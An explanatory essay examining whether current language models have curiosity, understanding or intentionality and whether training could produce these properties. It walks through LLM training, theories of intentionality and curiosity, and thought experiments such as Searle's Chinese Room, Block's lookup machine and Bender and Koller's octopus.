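# Do Current AI Systems Have Curiosity, Understanding or Intentionality, and Can Training Produce Them?

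## The three properties, and what "trained" and "built in" mean

Large language models are computer systems that learn from text to produce text. Chatbots built on them hold conversations and answer questions, and agents built on them can also search the web, write and run code, and work through tasks with many steps. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of these systems is curious, understands anything, or has internal states that are about the world. They also disagree about whether training could produce these properties, whether designers would have to build them in, or whether neither would be enough.

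Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. Language models now appear to do this, so the debate has shifted from what machines can say to what, if anything, underlies their answers. Researchers studying the same system reach opposite conclusions, and Millière and Buckner attribute much of this disagreement to unstated assumptions about meaning, representation and mind. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on how the terms are defined.

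### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight. Engineers choose an architecture (how the layers connect) and an objective (a score for how well the network is doing), but they do not write the rules that turn the network's input into its output. Instead, an algorithm adjusts the weights, example after example, to improve the score.

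Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", as Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, illustrate. The objective is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Formally, the network learns to estimate

P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible token tᵢ given the sequence so far. After "To be or not to", a well-trained network puts most of the probability on "be". To write, it produces a likely token, adds that token to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, whose main device, attention, lets the representation of each token take up information from others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows "it" to draw on "class".

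This first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of words and produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn the base model into a product through post-training. They train it on examples of prompts with good responses, then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it produces more of what people prefer. For "reasoning" models, they also reward success at tasks such as mathematics problems, and the model learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

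A chatbot replies and waits for the next message, while an agent acts, observes the result and adjusts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles prompts, calls tools, keeps records and feeds results back to the model in a loop, with no person needed at each turn. The harness complicates any question about what "the AI" has. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that tools, external memory and wrappers shape the behaviour of deployed products along with the model itself. If an agent returns each morning to a file of unanswered questions, some of that persistence comes from the file and the loop.

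### Intentionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines the term as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, just as the name "Fido" stands for a particular dog. Intentionality is easily confused with intending. An intention to go out is one intentional state, but so are beliefs, hopes and hatreds, and a system might have states about the world without planning anything.

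Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that every mental state has an object. When we love or desire, for example, we love or desire something. The object need not exist, so a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. In ordinary physical relations, such as that between a cause and its effect, both things must be real. Brentano concluded that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and nothing else does.

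A book's sentences are about things even though a book has no mind. The usual explanation, which Tim Crane sets out in *Intentionality* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), is that the sentences are about things only because writers and readers interpret them. This is called derived intentionality. A person's belief that Paris is in France has original intentionality, meaning it is about Paris without anybody having to read it that way.

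A thermometer is harder to classify than the book or the person. Its numbers mean something only because people printed them and know how to use them. But the column rises and falls with the temperature whether or not anyone looks, much as smoke goes with fire, and some philosophers hope to explain all aboutness, including that of human thought, through regular causal connections of this kind. Fred Dretske used a compass as an example. *Dretske's Compass*, course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, presents a version in which the needle indicates magnetic north but not the habitat of polar bears, even if the bears live in that direction. Reports of belief are selective in the same way, so the compass seems to have a little original intentionality.

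Few philosophers would consider this enough. Crane denies that this sort of selectivity is a sufficient test of aboutness, and the causal approach has a harder problem explaining error. Smoke without fire is not a mistake by the smoke. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a freezing room is wrong, but apparently only by the standard its makers set. A state with original intentionality should be able to be wrong by a standard of its own, and theories of content differ over where that standard could come from.

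A chatbot's sentence about Paris means at least as much to its reader as the same sentence in a guidebook. It is an open question whether anything inside the system is itself about Paris, regardless of how readers interpret it. Even if something is, that wouldn't show that the system believes anything. Beliefs, desires and intentions are what philosophers call propositional attitudes. They require more than a state that carries information. Perhaps the state must also play a stable role in guiding what the system does.

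### Understanding

Someone who knows no Finnish can copy a Finnish sentence perfectly without understanding it. Discussions of AI describe this as a gap between syntax, the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, what the symbols mean. Whatever bridges this gap by connecting a symbol to the thing it stands for is called grounding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty of grounding with a learner who has only a dictionary, in which every definition leads to more words and never to the things they stand for. A model that learns from text alone seems to be in the same position, though whether it is depends on one's theory of meaning.

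Understanding why the coffee spilled is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with plain knowledge. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding the rain means grasping connections, typically causes or other relations of dependence. For Robert Nozick, understanding also places a thing in a network of possibilities. This suggests testing for understanding by changing the conditions and checking whether the answers change as they should.

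Philosophers also disagree about what a person grasps when they understand something in this sense. Some say it is how the person's beliefs support and explain each other. Others say it is how things in the world depend on each other, and that beliefs, maps and diagrams are only means of grasping this. The disagreement matters for systems that learn from text. Text is full of statements that bear on other statements, so a system that learned those relations would already have much of what the first view requires. On the second view, it would still be an open question whether the system had grasped the causes or only how people write about them.

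Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding, the "aha", is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often feel they understand things that they don't. So a chatbot's report of an insight would be weak evidence that it understands, even if the report were sincere. And a system that lacks the feeling could still grasp how an engine works.

Researchers also use their own criteria for understanding. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Chen and colleagues in which a machine may understand on an ability-based account, because it behaves well and passes tests, but not on a model-based account, because its internal representations are poor. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks what it finds inside the network, from concepts, to factual connections that the model keeps up to date, to compact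 principles that replace memorised facts. *Six misconceptions* attributes functional understanding to models, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not the embodied, experiential kind that humans have. Some of the apparent disagreement between such papers comes from their different definitions of understanding.

### Curiosity

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, classified curiosity along two dimensions. The first separates perceptual curiosity, which draws an animal or infant towards a new sight or sound and fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge and which he thought predominantly human. The second separates specific curiosity, the wish for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation, as in boredom. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and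 neuroscience of curiosity*, give the examples of monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles with no food on offer and rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze.

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, proposed that curiosity is a kind of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in what they know. In his account, a little information increases curiosity, much as a little food can increase hunger. Kang and colleagues (2009) found a matching pattern with trivia questions. People were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or felt sure of it. They were most curious in between, and some would then pay for an answer they could have had free after the session.

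A program that steers its camera towards unfamiliar images fits the description of perceptual curiosity well enough. It would fit Loewenstein's account of curiosity only if something in it also registered what it does not know.

Either kind of behaviour can also serve some further purpose. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, even one who cares only about money, has to try unfamiliar machines now and then, since one of them may pay better. This is instrumental exploration, and people are good at it. Wilson and colleagues found that people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Intrinsic curiosity is seeking information for its own sake. Something like it appeared in a related experiment by Wittmann and colleagues, where the options were pictures and people tended to choose new ones although newness had no bearing on the payouts. Kidd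 and Hayden describe this tendency as a "novelty bonus", as if the brain added extra value to whatever was unfamiliar.

The two are hard to tell apart from outside. A monkey that performs a task to look around the room may like looking, or may expect what it sees to be useful. Kidd and Hayden find the problem serious enough that they set the distinction aside and treat curiosity broadly as a drive for information. The distinction is easier to draw for some artificial agents, because engineers wrote the reward and can check whether it favors information for its own sake. Language models are more like the monkey, because nobody wrote down what they seek, if they seek anything.

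Information-seeking does not need much machinery, either. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches a new patch locally for about fifteen minutes and then makes large, directed moves elsewhere. A circuit of three neurons could plausibly implement this strategy. Few people would say the worm understands its surroundings. A system can seek information well without understanding much, and in principle it could also understand a great deal without seeking more information.

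Some philosophers think curiosity requires a motive of the seeker's own. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard defines curiosity as a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge and understanding, and argues that the chatbots of mid-2023 had none because they pursued nothing unless told to. This argument fits a chatbot waiting for a prompt better than an agent that decides for itself what to look up next, though a person usually still sets the agent's task. Brainard's deeper requirement is that it should matter to the system whether it learns, and more independence does not obviously ensure that.

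### Three ways to come by a property

Designers can build a property in through the architecture or a term in the reward. For instance, an agent that learns by trial and error might get extra reward for reaching situations it has not encountered before.

Developers can train a model for a property by rewarding the behaviour they want or by having the model imitate examples of it. Chatbots learn to follow instructions this way. A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. After training on examples of questions with helpful answers, it answers the question.

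The property can also be a by-product of training, arising because it helps with some other objective. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a network has to connect the verb with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". No one rewards the network for finding the subject, but doing so improves its predictions. Millière and Buckner report two experiments on this. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on sentences in which the subject and verb were side by side, and the models still got agreement right when many words came between them, so they had learned something general. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model made more agreement errors, so its output depended on that information.

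Because of such by-products, Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot reason or understand. They call this the redescription fallacy. Keller and Eisenmann make the same case using evolution, whose "objectives" of survival and reproduction have led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. These arguments remove a reason to deny that training can produce such capacities, but someone still has to examine the trained network to show that any particular capacity has arisen.

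With language models, though, it is often hard to tell whether a capacity was a by-product or something closer to imitation. A model that plays plausible chess is less surprising once one learns that its training text included thousands of game transcripts. The problem is greater for curiosity, because human writing is full of people asking questions, admitting ignorance and looking for answers, and a network that predicts such writing is learning to imitate them. Its questions may therefore be trained for, in the sense of copied, even if no developer ever rewarded it for asking one.

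### Why "trained or designed" is too coarse

A machine's behavior can be both designed and learned, though popular discussion tends to treat these as alternatives. For example, programmers might give an agent in a maze a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching scenes it cannot yet predict. This is an intrinsic reward, meaning one computed from the agent's own learning or surprise rather than from success at a task. The programmers write the bonus, but the agent learns to try doors and to turn back from rooms it has already seen.

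There is no purely trained system to compare it with either, since engineers also chose the transformer and the objective of predicting text. It is more useful to ask what the designers specified, what training encoded in the weights, and whether the behaviour would still appear without the specification. Researchers can test the last question by removing the bonus, training the system again, and comparing the behaviour.

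A drive can be genuine even if it is built in. Evolution presumably gave children their taste for novelty, and we don't call their curiosity fake for that reason. One objection is that engineers, unlike evolution, have purposes, so an engineered drive serves someone else's ends, as the thermometer's scale serves its reader. This is some reason to doubt that the agent's goals are its own. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the agent seeks information without expecting any further benefit, which is all that the thinner notion of intrinsic curiosity requires.

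### The main camps

Some think learning is enough, because a network with enough data and a suitable objective can acquire whatever internal organisation the property requires. Others think some structure or drive must be built in, much as linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition think children need innate constraints to learn the right grammar from the speech they hear. John Searle argued that no program is enough, however it was produced, because handling symbols by their form never amounts to understanding what they mean. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them gives the best account of what it does.

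There are milder positions in between. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) develops one on which it may be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a limited, graded way. It leaves open whether the models meet stricter standards for intentionality. A person could also consistently take different positions on different properties, for example that learning is enough for understanding how things work, that curiosity needs a designed drive, and that no program has original intentionality.

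The camps differ in what evidence would change their minds. Better test scores give Searle's followers no reason to reconsider, since they never denied that a program could produce the right answers. A strict interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a system from its behavior alone, without looking at its weights. Those who argue over learning and built-in structure, by contrast, would find it hard to explain away a network that acquired the property without the supposedly necessary ingredient.

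## Thought experiments: the Chinese Room and systems that learn

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one example a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's programs could make the same inference because his group had given them a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants.

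Some AI researchers thought that a program like this literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) called their position strong AI. On this view, a computer with the right program has a mind, whatever hardware it runs on. Searle's argument against strong AI is decades older than language models, but people still use it and its variants to deny that these models understand anything.

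### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the characters that come in, and he can follow them by looking only at shapes. Unknown to him, one pile is a restaurant script, another is a story, and the papers coming in are questions about the story. The rules are good enough that Chinese speakers outside take his answers for a native speaker's. They also send him stories and questions in English, which he reads and answers as any English speaker would. To the people outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, even though he has no idea what the Chinese stories are about.

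In the Chinese case, Searle does everything a computer running the program would do. He argued that if doing this doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either, because the computer has nothing he lacks.

The idea of using a person as a computer predates the Chinese Room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program that a person could carry out by following written instructions, without needing to know that the symbols stood for chess moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

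### The argument step by step

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument as premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, which are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

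Searle used the Chinese Room to support the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics. He also supported it by imagining that the man in the room gets bored and decides the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Searle argued that the system has no meaning of its own, because people can interpret formal symbols however they like.

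This is harder than he made it sound. A chess interpretation would have to make sense of every question and answer, in conversations of any length, and most interpretations would fail almost at once. Still, logicians can build rival interpretations that pass this test by systematically swapping what the words stand for. To rule those out, we need something besides the pattern of the symbols, such as their connections with the world.

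Searle denied only that a machine could think just because it ran a certain program, a narrower claim than many people attribute to him. He thought that machines can obviously think, since brains are machines, and he left open whether someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon. But wanting to know something, like understanding it, is a state about something. If Searle was right, then, a program alone could not produce intrinsic curiosity either, except in a thin sense that requires only information-seeking behaviour.

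### Does the man have to understand?

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man does the job of a computer's processor, which nobody expects to understand anything. Any understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook, notes and symbols. Defenders of this reply agree that symbols and meanings differ, but argue that the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that running the program fails to produce meaning.

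Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, so according to Searle the system wouldn't know it either. Searle added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

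But something inside a person may have an ability that the person lacks. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, where parts of the catcher's brain may solve equations that the catcher could never solve. David Cole and others go further, arguing that a running program might create a separate mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply. Cole points out that a real conversation would include questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and the Chinese answers would not describe Searle. A program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and deny in each that it knew the other. If anyone understood the Chinese, it would be someone other than Searle, much as a character in a video game is distinct from the console.

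This blocks Searle's inference from the man's ignorance to a complete absence of understanding, but it isn't a reason to believe that a second mind exists. Searle complained that his critics' only ground for believing in one was that the answers were good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also found it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could produce an understanding without affecting the consciousness of the person doing it.

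Language models have made this dispute less fanciful, because a single model can play many characters. In June 2026 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used this fact to argue against AI consciousness in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarises his example, in which someone asks a model for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. The model writes both parts, and nobody thinks it has created two conscious people. Chiang argues that if the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still as fictional as Caesar. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes his further claim that anyone open to conscious language models should also be open to consciousnesses lying dormant in every Word document that contains a chat transcript.

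The comparison with Word is weak, because a document only stores a conversation, while a model works out what comes next. The document is like the finished answers of the man in Searle's room, and no one in that debate thought the answers themselves understood Chinese. The point about fictional characters is stronger. It counts against the claim that the chatbot character is the mind that understands, but less clearly against the claim that the model understands, because a novelist understands what his fictional Caesar says.

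### Robots, water pipes and other people

Some critics agree with Searle that a computer in a closed room couldn't know what a hamburger is, and suggest putting the computer in a robot. With a camera and arms, it might learn to connect words with things as a child does. This robot reply is consistent with Searle's premises, because a causal connection with hamburgers isn't syntax. Searle noted that its defenders had already conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms. He doesn't know this, and he still doesn't understand the symbols.

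Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that connecting symbols to the world through a man who shuffles them doesn't give them meaning, and that another kind of connection might. Stevan Harnad also thinks that symbols need sensory and motor connections, though he defends Searle against the systems reply. The robot reply matters more now that many models take in images as well as text. Searle's answer extends easily to these models, since images also reach them as numbers. Whether it is a good answer depends on whether the right causal connections can produce meaning, and his thought experiment assumes that the man's view of those connections is the one that matters.

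Defenders of the brain-simulator reply propose a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. The program would then work in the same way as a brain that understands Chinese, which challenges the claim that syntax is not enough for understanding. Searle responded by replacing the rulebook with water pipes arranged like the neurons. The man opens and closes valves, and the right answers come out. Searle found it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the plumbing copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

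Searle's argument has changed here. The original case relied on the man's ability to report that he didn't understand Chinese. The pipes can't report anything, so Searle needs the reader to feel sure that plumbing can't understand. But neurons releasing chemicals don't look as if they could understand either. Another difficulty arises if we imagine that surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons one at a time with artificial ones that do the same job, and he goes on talking as before. As Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out, Searle's view seems to imply that at some point the patient would stop meaning anything by his words, although neither he nor anyone else need notice. Searle can accept this, but it is hard to say when or why it would happen.

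People judge whether others understand by their behaviour, and according to the other minds reply, the same evidence should be enough for computers. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. He also granted that we would be right to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind until we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

Critics reply that if understanding made no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured it, because it would not have helped any animal survive or reproduce. Searle could reply that understanding helps cause the behaviour in brains, while something else causes it in machines. This position is consistent, and it implies that good conversation is strong evidence of understanding in a person but weak evidence in a program. However, it requires some independent account of what brains have and programs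 lack.

### Networks, the gym and the luminous room

In January 1990 *Scientific American* printed Searle's argument next to *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese and doubted that programs like Schank's would ever lead to thinking machines. But they thought Searle wasn't entitled to his premise about syntax and semantics, because it was almost the same as his conclusion, so anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premise too.

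Churchland and Churchland used a parallel case to show how an argument like Searle's can go wrong. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Their imagined opponent of Maxwell argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces are not enough for luminance. As proof, the opponent has a man wave a magnet in a dark room, which stays dark. The moving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low to see, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The experiment appeals to people because they don't know what light is, and Churchland and Churchland thought that Searle's room appeals to them through a similar ignorance of what understanding is.

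Searle replied that the cases are different. Physics explains light by the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, but symbols as such have no physical effects, because the same program can run on silicon, on beer cans and windmills, or on a man with a rulebook. If the defenders of strong AI appeal to the physics of the hardware, they give up the claim that only the program matters.

This answer depends on treating a program as an abstract text. A running program is a physical process in which one state causes the next in an organised way, and most defenders of machine understanding think this causal organisation is what matters. Margaret Boden similarly argues that a program isn't pure syntax, since it makes a machine do things. Searle would say that the organisation still isn't enough, but that repeats the disputed premise, which the Chinese Room thought experiment hasn't proved.

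Churchland and Churchland's second objection is more relevant to current AI because it concerns artificial neural networks, from which language models descend. These networks turn one list of numbers into another. Churchland and Churchland argued that they don't do this by applying rules to symbols, so the premise that programs are purely formal doesn't describe them. An argument against symbol-manipulating machines, they concluded, therefore doesn't apply to these networks.

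Searle answered that a serial computer can carry out any computation that a parallel network can. He also imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit or connection. Together they produce correct Chinese answers, but none of them understands a word of Chinese. Churchland and Churchland replied that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They added that a gym on the scale of a human brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought such a gym might well think if someone could assemble it.

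Searle had the better argument about whether a network is a program, since today's networks run on ordinary digital chips and a person could do the arithmetic by hand. A model with a trillion weights, if it uses all of them, needs about two trillion multiplications and additions for each token, which is a word or part of one. At one operation a second, the man in the room would take about 63,000 years to produce a single token. His slowness doesn't prove that anything in the room understands, but it makes it unwise to trust anyone's sense of what would obviously be missing.

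A 2026 paper by Adrian de Wynter updates the gym example. According to the abstract, which Language Log reproduces, de Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II*, and argues that LEGO or the Greater Boston Area could in principle run one too. He concludes that researchers need explicit criteria for understanding, because otherwise people's judgements depend on what the network runs on. Unlike Searle, he does not conclude that language models lack understanding.

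### When nobody wrote the rulebook

Schank's group wrote restaurant scripts by hand, and Searle's rulebook also has authors. A language model's rules come from training instead.

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright argues that this difference defeats the Chinese Room argument. A trained model represents each word by a long list of numbers, like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings end up close together. In a toy version with two dimensions, lethality and speed, a tiger might be at (10, 10) and a rattlesnake at (8, 3). Wright thinks this gives the model a kind of semantics that Searle's rulebook lacked. He answers the objection that the model relates words only to other words by noting that newer models also take images. For example, someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and then ask what desserts to make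 with it.

Kim makes a more cautious argument in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*. Kim thinks the room is persuasive because of two details. The rulebook is fixed and treats its symbols as unrelated items, so that "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other word. The man also can't tell what kind of subject he is dealing with. Citing evidence from inside trained networks, Kim argues that they differ on both points. Kim concludes that the intuition needs a new defence before anyone applies it to these networks, but doesn't conclude that they understand.

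Defenders of Searle reply that weights are still a program. Robert Kurland writes in *Syntax, Semantics, Soul* (Catholic World Report, 2026) that a model's rulebook consists of billions of parameters, but "it is still only a rulebook". Searle had already said that his argument applied to any formal principles. The man in the room could follow learned rules as easily as written ones. He could even carry out the training by adjusting numbers on paper according to instructions, and he would still not know any Chinese. If someone handed him the list of numbers for "tiger", he could not tell that it had anything to do with tigers.

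I think this answer succeeds against the claim that learning alone refutes the argument.

  

The man understands no more Chinese with a learned rulebook than with a hand-written one, so anyone who thinks his ignorance settles the question has no reason to change their mind. Learning matters to people who already accept the systems reply and want to know what the rest of the system contains. A hand-written rulebook contains little beyond what its programmers put there, but a trained network may contain structure that nobody designed, and researchers can look for it.

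Learning also weakens Searle's side claim that the apparent intentionality of computers exists only in the minds of their programmers and users. The engineers who train a language model needn't have any interpretation of its weights in mind. But the people who wrote the training text meant something by it, so a sceptic can still say the model's meanings are borrowed from them.

### A machine that only looks things up

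Searle's argument applies to every program, but another thought experiment applies only to certain kinds. It challenges the idea that anything able to converse sensibly is intelligent, however it works inside.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), first strengthened that idea as far as he could. He pointed out that human judges are unreliable because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone mentioned their father, for example, it replied with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore set aside the judge's verdict and considered whether a system had the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say.

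He then described a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, that would have this capacity but no intelligence. There are only finitely many possible conversations of a limited length. Programmers store all those in which the machine's replies are sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and prints the next line. The machine only looks up its answers, and the intelligence in them belongs to the programmers.

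The numbers show how far this is from anything real. Take exchanges of just 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible exchanges is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most possible exchanges are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, a lookup table covering every sensible exchange of 100 tokens would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a large language model has roughly 10¹² weights. A language model therefore can't be a table of this kind. It has to reuse what it has stored across a vast number of different conversations.

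That doesn't establish what it reuses. Weizenbaum's program also handled unlimited inputs with very little code, by using shallow tricks. A language model might combine memorised passages with many such tricks, or it might have learned general principles, or some of each. If a small program answers a wide range of new questions well, that is better evidence of general principles than if it answers them badly, but we can't tell how much better from the count alone.

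The machine's impossible size doesn't refute Block either, because his argument needs the machine only to be possible in principle. If Blockhead could exist and would not be intelligent, then sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, and the processing behind it matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a critique of Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its inner processes. Block's conclusion also leaves more room for AI than Searle's does. He insisted that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be as intelligent as humans, and nothing in his argument rules out a program with the right kind of processing.

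### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about learning from text. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place.

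Small talk goes well. Then the islander invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. The octopus has never encountered coconuts or rope, so it can offer only vague encouragement. Finally, a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fend it off with some sticks, but the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

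Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made a claim about training data. They allowed that a computer might learn meaning from data that connected words with the world, while Searle thought that no data would help. They also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently demanding test, whereas Searle assumed the machine's answers would be perfect.

The simplest version of that prediction has not held up well. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question and got useless replies, but current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. One defence of the prediction is that the octopus overheard only two people, while a language model learns from trillions of words, many of them about bears. This is true, but anyone who makes this defence concedes that enough text can supply what the octopus lacked, at least for giving good answers.

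Another defence is that current models are no longer trained on form alone. They also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers, and the results of running code. If so, the octopus is a poor model of them, and we can't use the argument to judge whether they understand. A more basic objection is that what people write depends partly on how the world is, so even a reader who has never seen the world can learn about it from text. A person blind from birth, for example, can learn a good deal about colours from conversation. Whether such a learner's words refer to the things themselves, or the learner knows only how people talk about them, depends on one's theory of meaning.

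### Brains, bodies and something at stake

Searle also had his own account of the mind, which he later called biological naturalism. He held that brains cause minds through specific biological processes, as stomachs cause digestion. Certain kinds of thirst, for example, come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus under the influence of the hormone angiotensin II. Anything else with a mind would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. A simulation has only the pattern of those processes, so Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to understand than to expect a simulated stomach to digest a pizza.

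A simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, but a simulation of a calculator really does add. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, points out that only people and animals used to lift things, and that nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts. Masley also argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on conscious experience. A good enough simulation of understanding would be real understanding if understanding is a matter of what a system can do with information, but it might not be if understanding requires a particular biological process or conscious experience. By 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion in terms of consciousness, so the two sides may partly be talking about different things.

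Searle's larger difficulty is saying which causal powers are necessary. Churchland and Churchland remarked that an artificial mind presumably needn't have all of the brain's powers, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. They pointed to Carver Mead's electronic retina, which responded to real light much as a cat's retina does, without any neurochemicals. Searle agreed that other materials might have the necessary powers. But until someone identifies those powers, his view gives no way to check whether a machine has them.

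Other philosophers suggest that computers lack understanding because nothing matters to them. John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson argued that meaning begins with living things, which must keep themselves going or die. On their view, sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it, and a bacterium that swims towards poison has made a mistake by its own standard. This is an attractive answer to the problem of error from the previous section, where a stuck thermometer was wrong only by its makers' standard. A language model has no metabolism, and being wrong about Paris has no obvious consequences for it.

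Chiang's essay makes a related claim about emotion. *bodies. they're gonna need bodies* (botwerks, 2026) quotes his argument that desperation is inseparable from stress hormones flooding the body. A bodily requirement is more plausible for desperation than for the belief that Paris is in France, and extending it to such beliefs would take a further argument. Having something at stake may explain why a creature cares whether it is right, but it is less clear that caring is necessary for being right or wrong. It is also not clear that only living things could have something at stake. Tom Ziemke has argued that robots with layered systems for regulating their own bodies might ground both emotion and meaning.

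### What a thought experiment can establish

Kim contrasts two philosophers' accounts of how thought experiments can teach us anything. John Norton regards a thought experiment as an argument in disguise, which is only as good as its premises. Tamar Gendler thinks that imagining a scene can also produce intuitions that no list of premises captures. On Norton's account, the details of Searle's room can be ignored once the premises are stated, and the disputed premise needs independent support. On Gendler's account, the details help produce the intuition, so it matters that they include a man, a book and a manageable pile of paper, and leave out the 63,000 years.

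Intuitions about such cases are also easy to reverse. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. He argued that these neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity could produce a mind that understood English, and that they would be wrong. Churchland and Churchland give historical examples of the same mistake. George Berkeley could not see how waves in the air could be sound, and Goethe could not see how small particles could be light.

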